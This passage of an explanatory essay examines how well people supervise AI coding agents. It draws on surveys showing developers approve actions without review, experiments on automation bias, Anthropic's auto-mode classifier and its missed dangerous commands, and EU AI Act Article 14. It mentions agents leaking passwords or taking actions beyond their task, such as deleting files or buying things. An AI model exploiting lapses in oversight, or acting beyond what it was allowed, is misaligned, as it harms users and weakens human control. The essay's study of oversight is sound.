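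Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Approvals matter even when the code is good, because an agent can leak a password while producing flawless code. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code line by line did approve some risky actions less casually.

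Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more, and the difference remained.

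Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48 per cent of the survey respondents said that they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster. The interviews and the survey both relied on volunteers' own descriptions of what they do, and people who describe themselves as careful may be less so in practice.

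### Skilled supervision or fading attention

Anthropic interprets fewer approvals and more interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users control the agent much as Frankfurt's driver controls his coasting car, by being ready to intervene. The surveys give this some support. In Wu's survey, 57 per cent of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and in Salerno's, 69 per cent interrupted, redirected or stopped agents.

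The figures also fit a decline in attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading about Anthropic's results that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They leave 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted and run far more of their sessions without approvals than beginners do. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also have taken on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, rather than becoming so through experience.

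People in Anthropic's sample most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Wu's respondents most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent). Only about a third intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Most interruptions therefore seem to be steering, which gives a person more control than a veto alone. But a higher rate of steering does not show that people catch more dangerous steps.

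Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom were more careful in other ways, as would be expected if experienced users had replaced approvals with other precautions. More autonomy in some kind of work went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of a safeguard in none of 110. They did not measure how closely developers watched the agent while it ran, so some may have compensated in that way.

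For approval prompts, the evidence better supports fading attention. A third of Salerno's respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session. For interruptions, the question remains open. To settle it, someone would have to plant harmful steps in the work of beginners and experienced users and count how many each group stopped in time. Even a good result might apply only to programming, where people can test what the agent produces. Anthropic notes that the shift towards monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

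### Experiments on relying on automated advice

Yan tested 113 people without a software background. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day with 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and they still approved 40.3 per cent of the requests that went beyond the tasks.

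Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Without that item, the approval rate was about 32 per cent. But a third of the group also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. They reported high control under every arrangement Yan tested, so here too, how much control people felt was a poor guide to what they prevented.

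A person who is unsure about an action can protect herself by withholding approval. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that AI advice makes people less willing to hold back. In their five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the questions when they had no AI and 6 per cent when they could consult one.

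In the third experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI less often than the others did, and with its advice available they got 17 per cent right instead of 10. They still declined only 2 per cent of the questions. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and people without money at stake declined 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without advice. Someone supervising an agent is in a similar position, because she sees its proposal before she has formed her own view. But Marcoccia and colleagues asked trivial questions, and someone about to lose her files may hesitate more than someone guessing the colour of a costume.

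Experts also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

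### Deciding in advance or leaving it to a program

If people are poor at judging actions one by one, they might do better to set rules beforehand. Yan gave another group four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things, and let them choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action. They then approved 67 per cent of the excessive requests they saw. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided everything case by case.

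Anthropic chose a different solution. In its "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual plans since August 2026, a second program examines each step and blocks those it classes as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent) in the experiment with paid testers.

The program allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the two together would have let 110 through. At their usual rate of 13.6 per cent, the testers would have refused about 16. The dangerous commands they refused were mostly ones that the program also blocked. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For that to help, those people would need more time or information than the testers had.

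### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

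Because of the last condition, S in the timing inequality should include the time it takes to reach a state in which stopping does no harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database, for example, may leave half the records in each place. Article 14 also requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the developers in Wu's survey who knew about problems with agents were less careful than the others.

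The article requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a system or how many errors she must catch. A stop button that nobody could press in time would hardly count as effective oversight, but regulators and courts will have to decide where the limit lies. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, but for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

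These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files, so even then Article 14 will not require a stop button for many of the agents in these studies.
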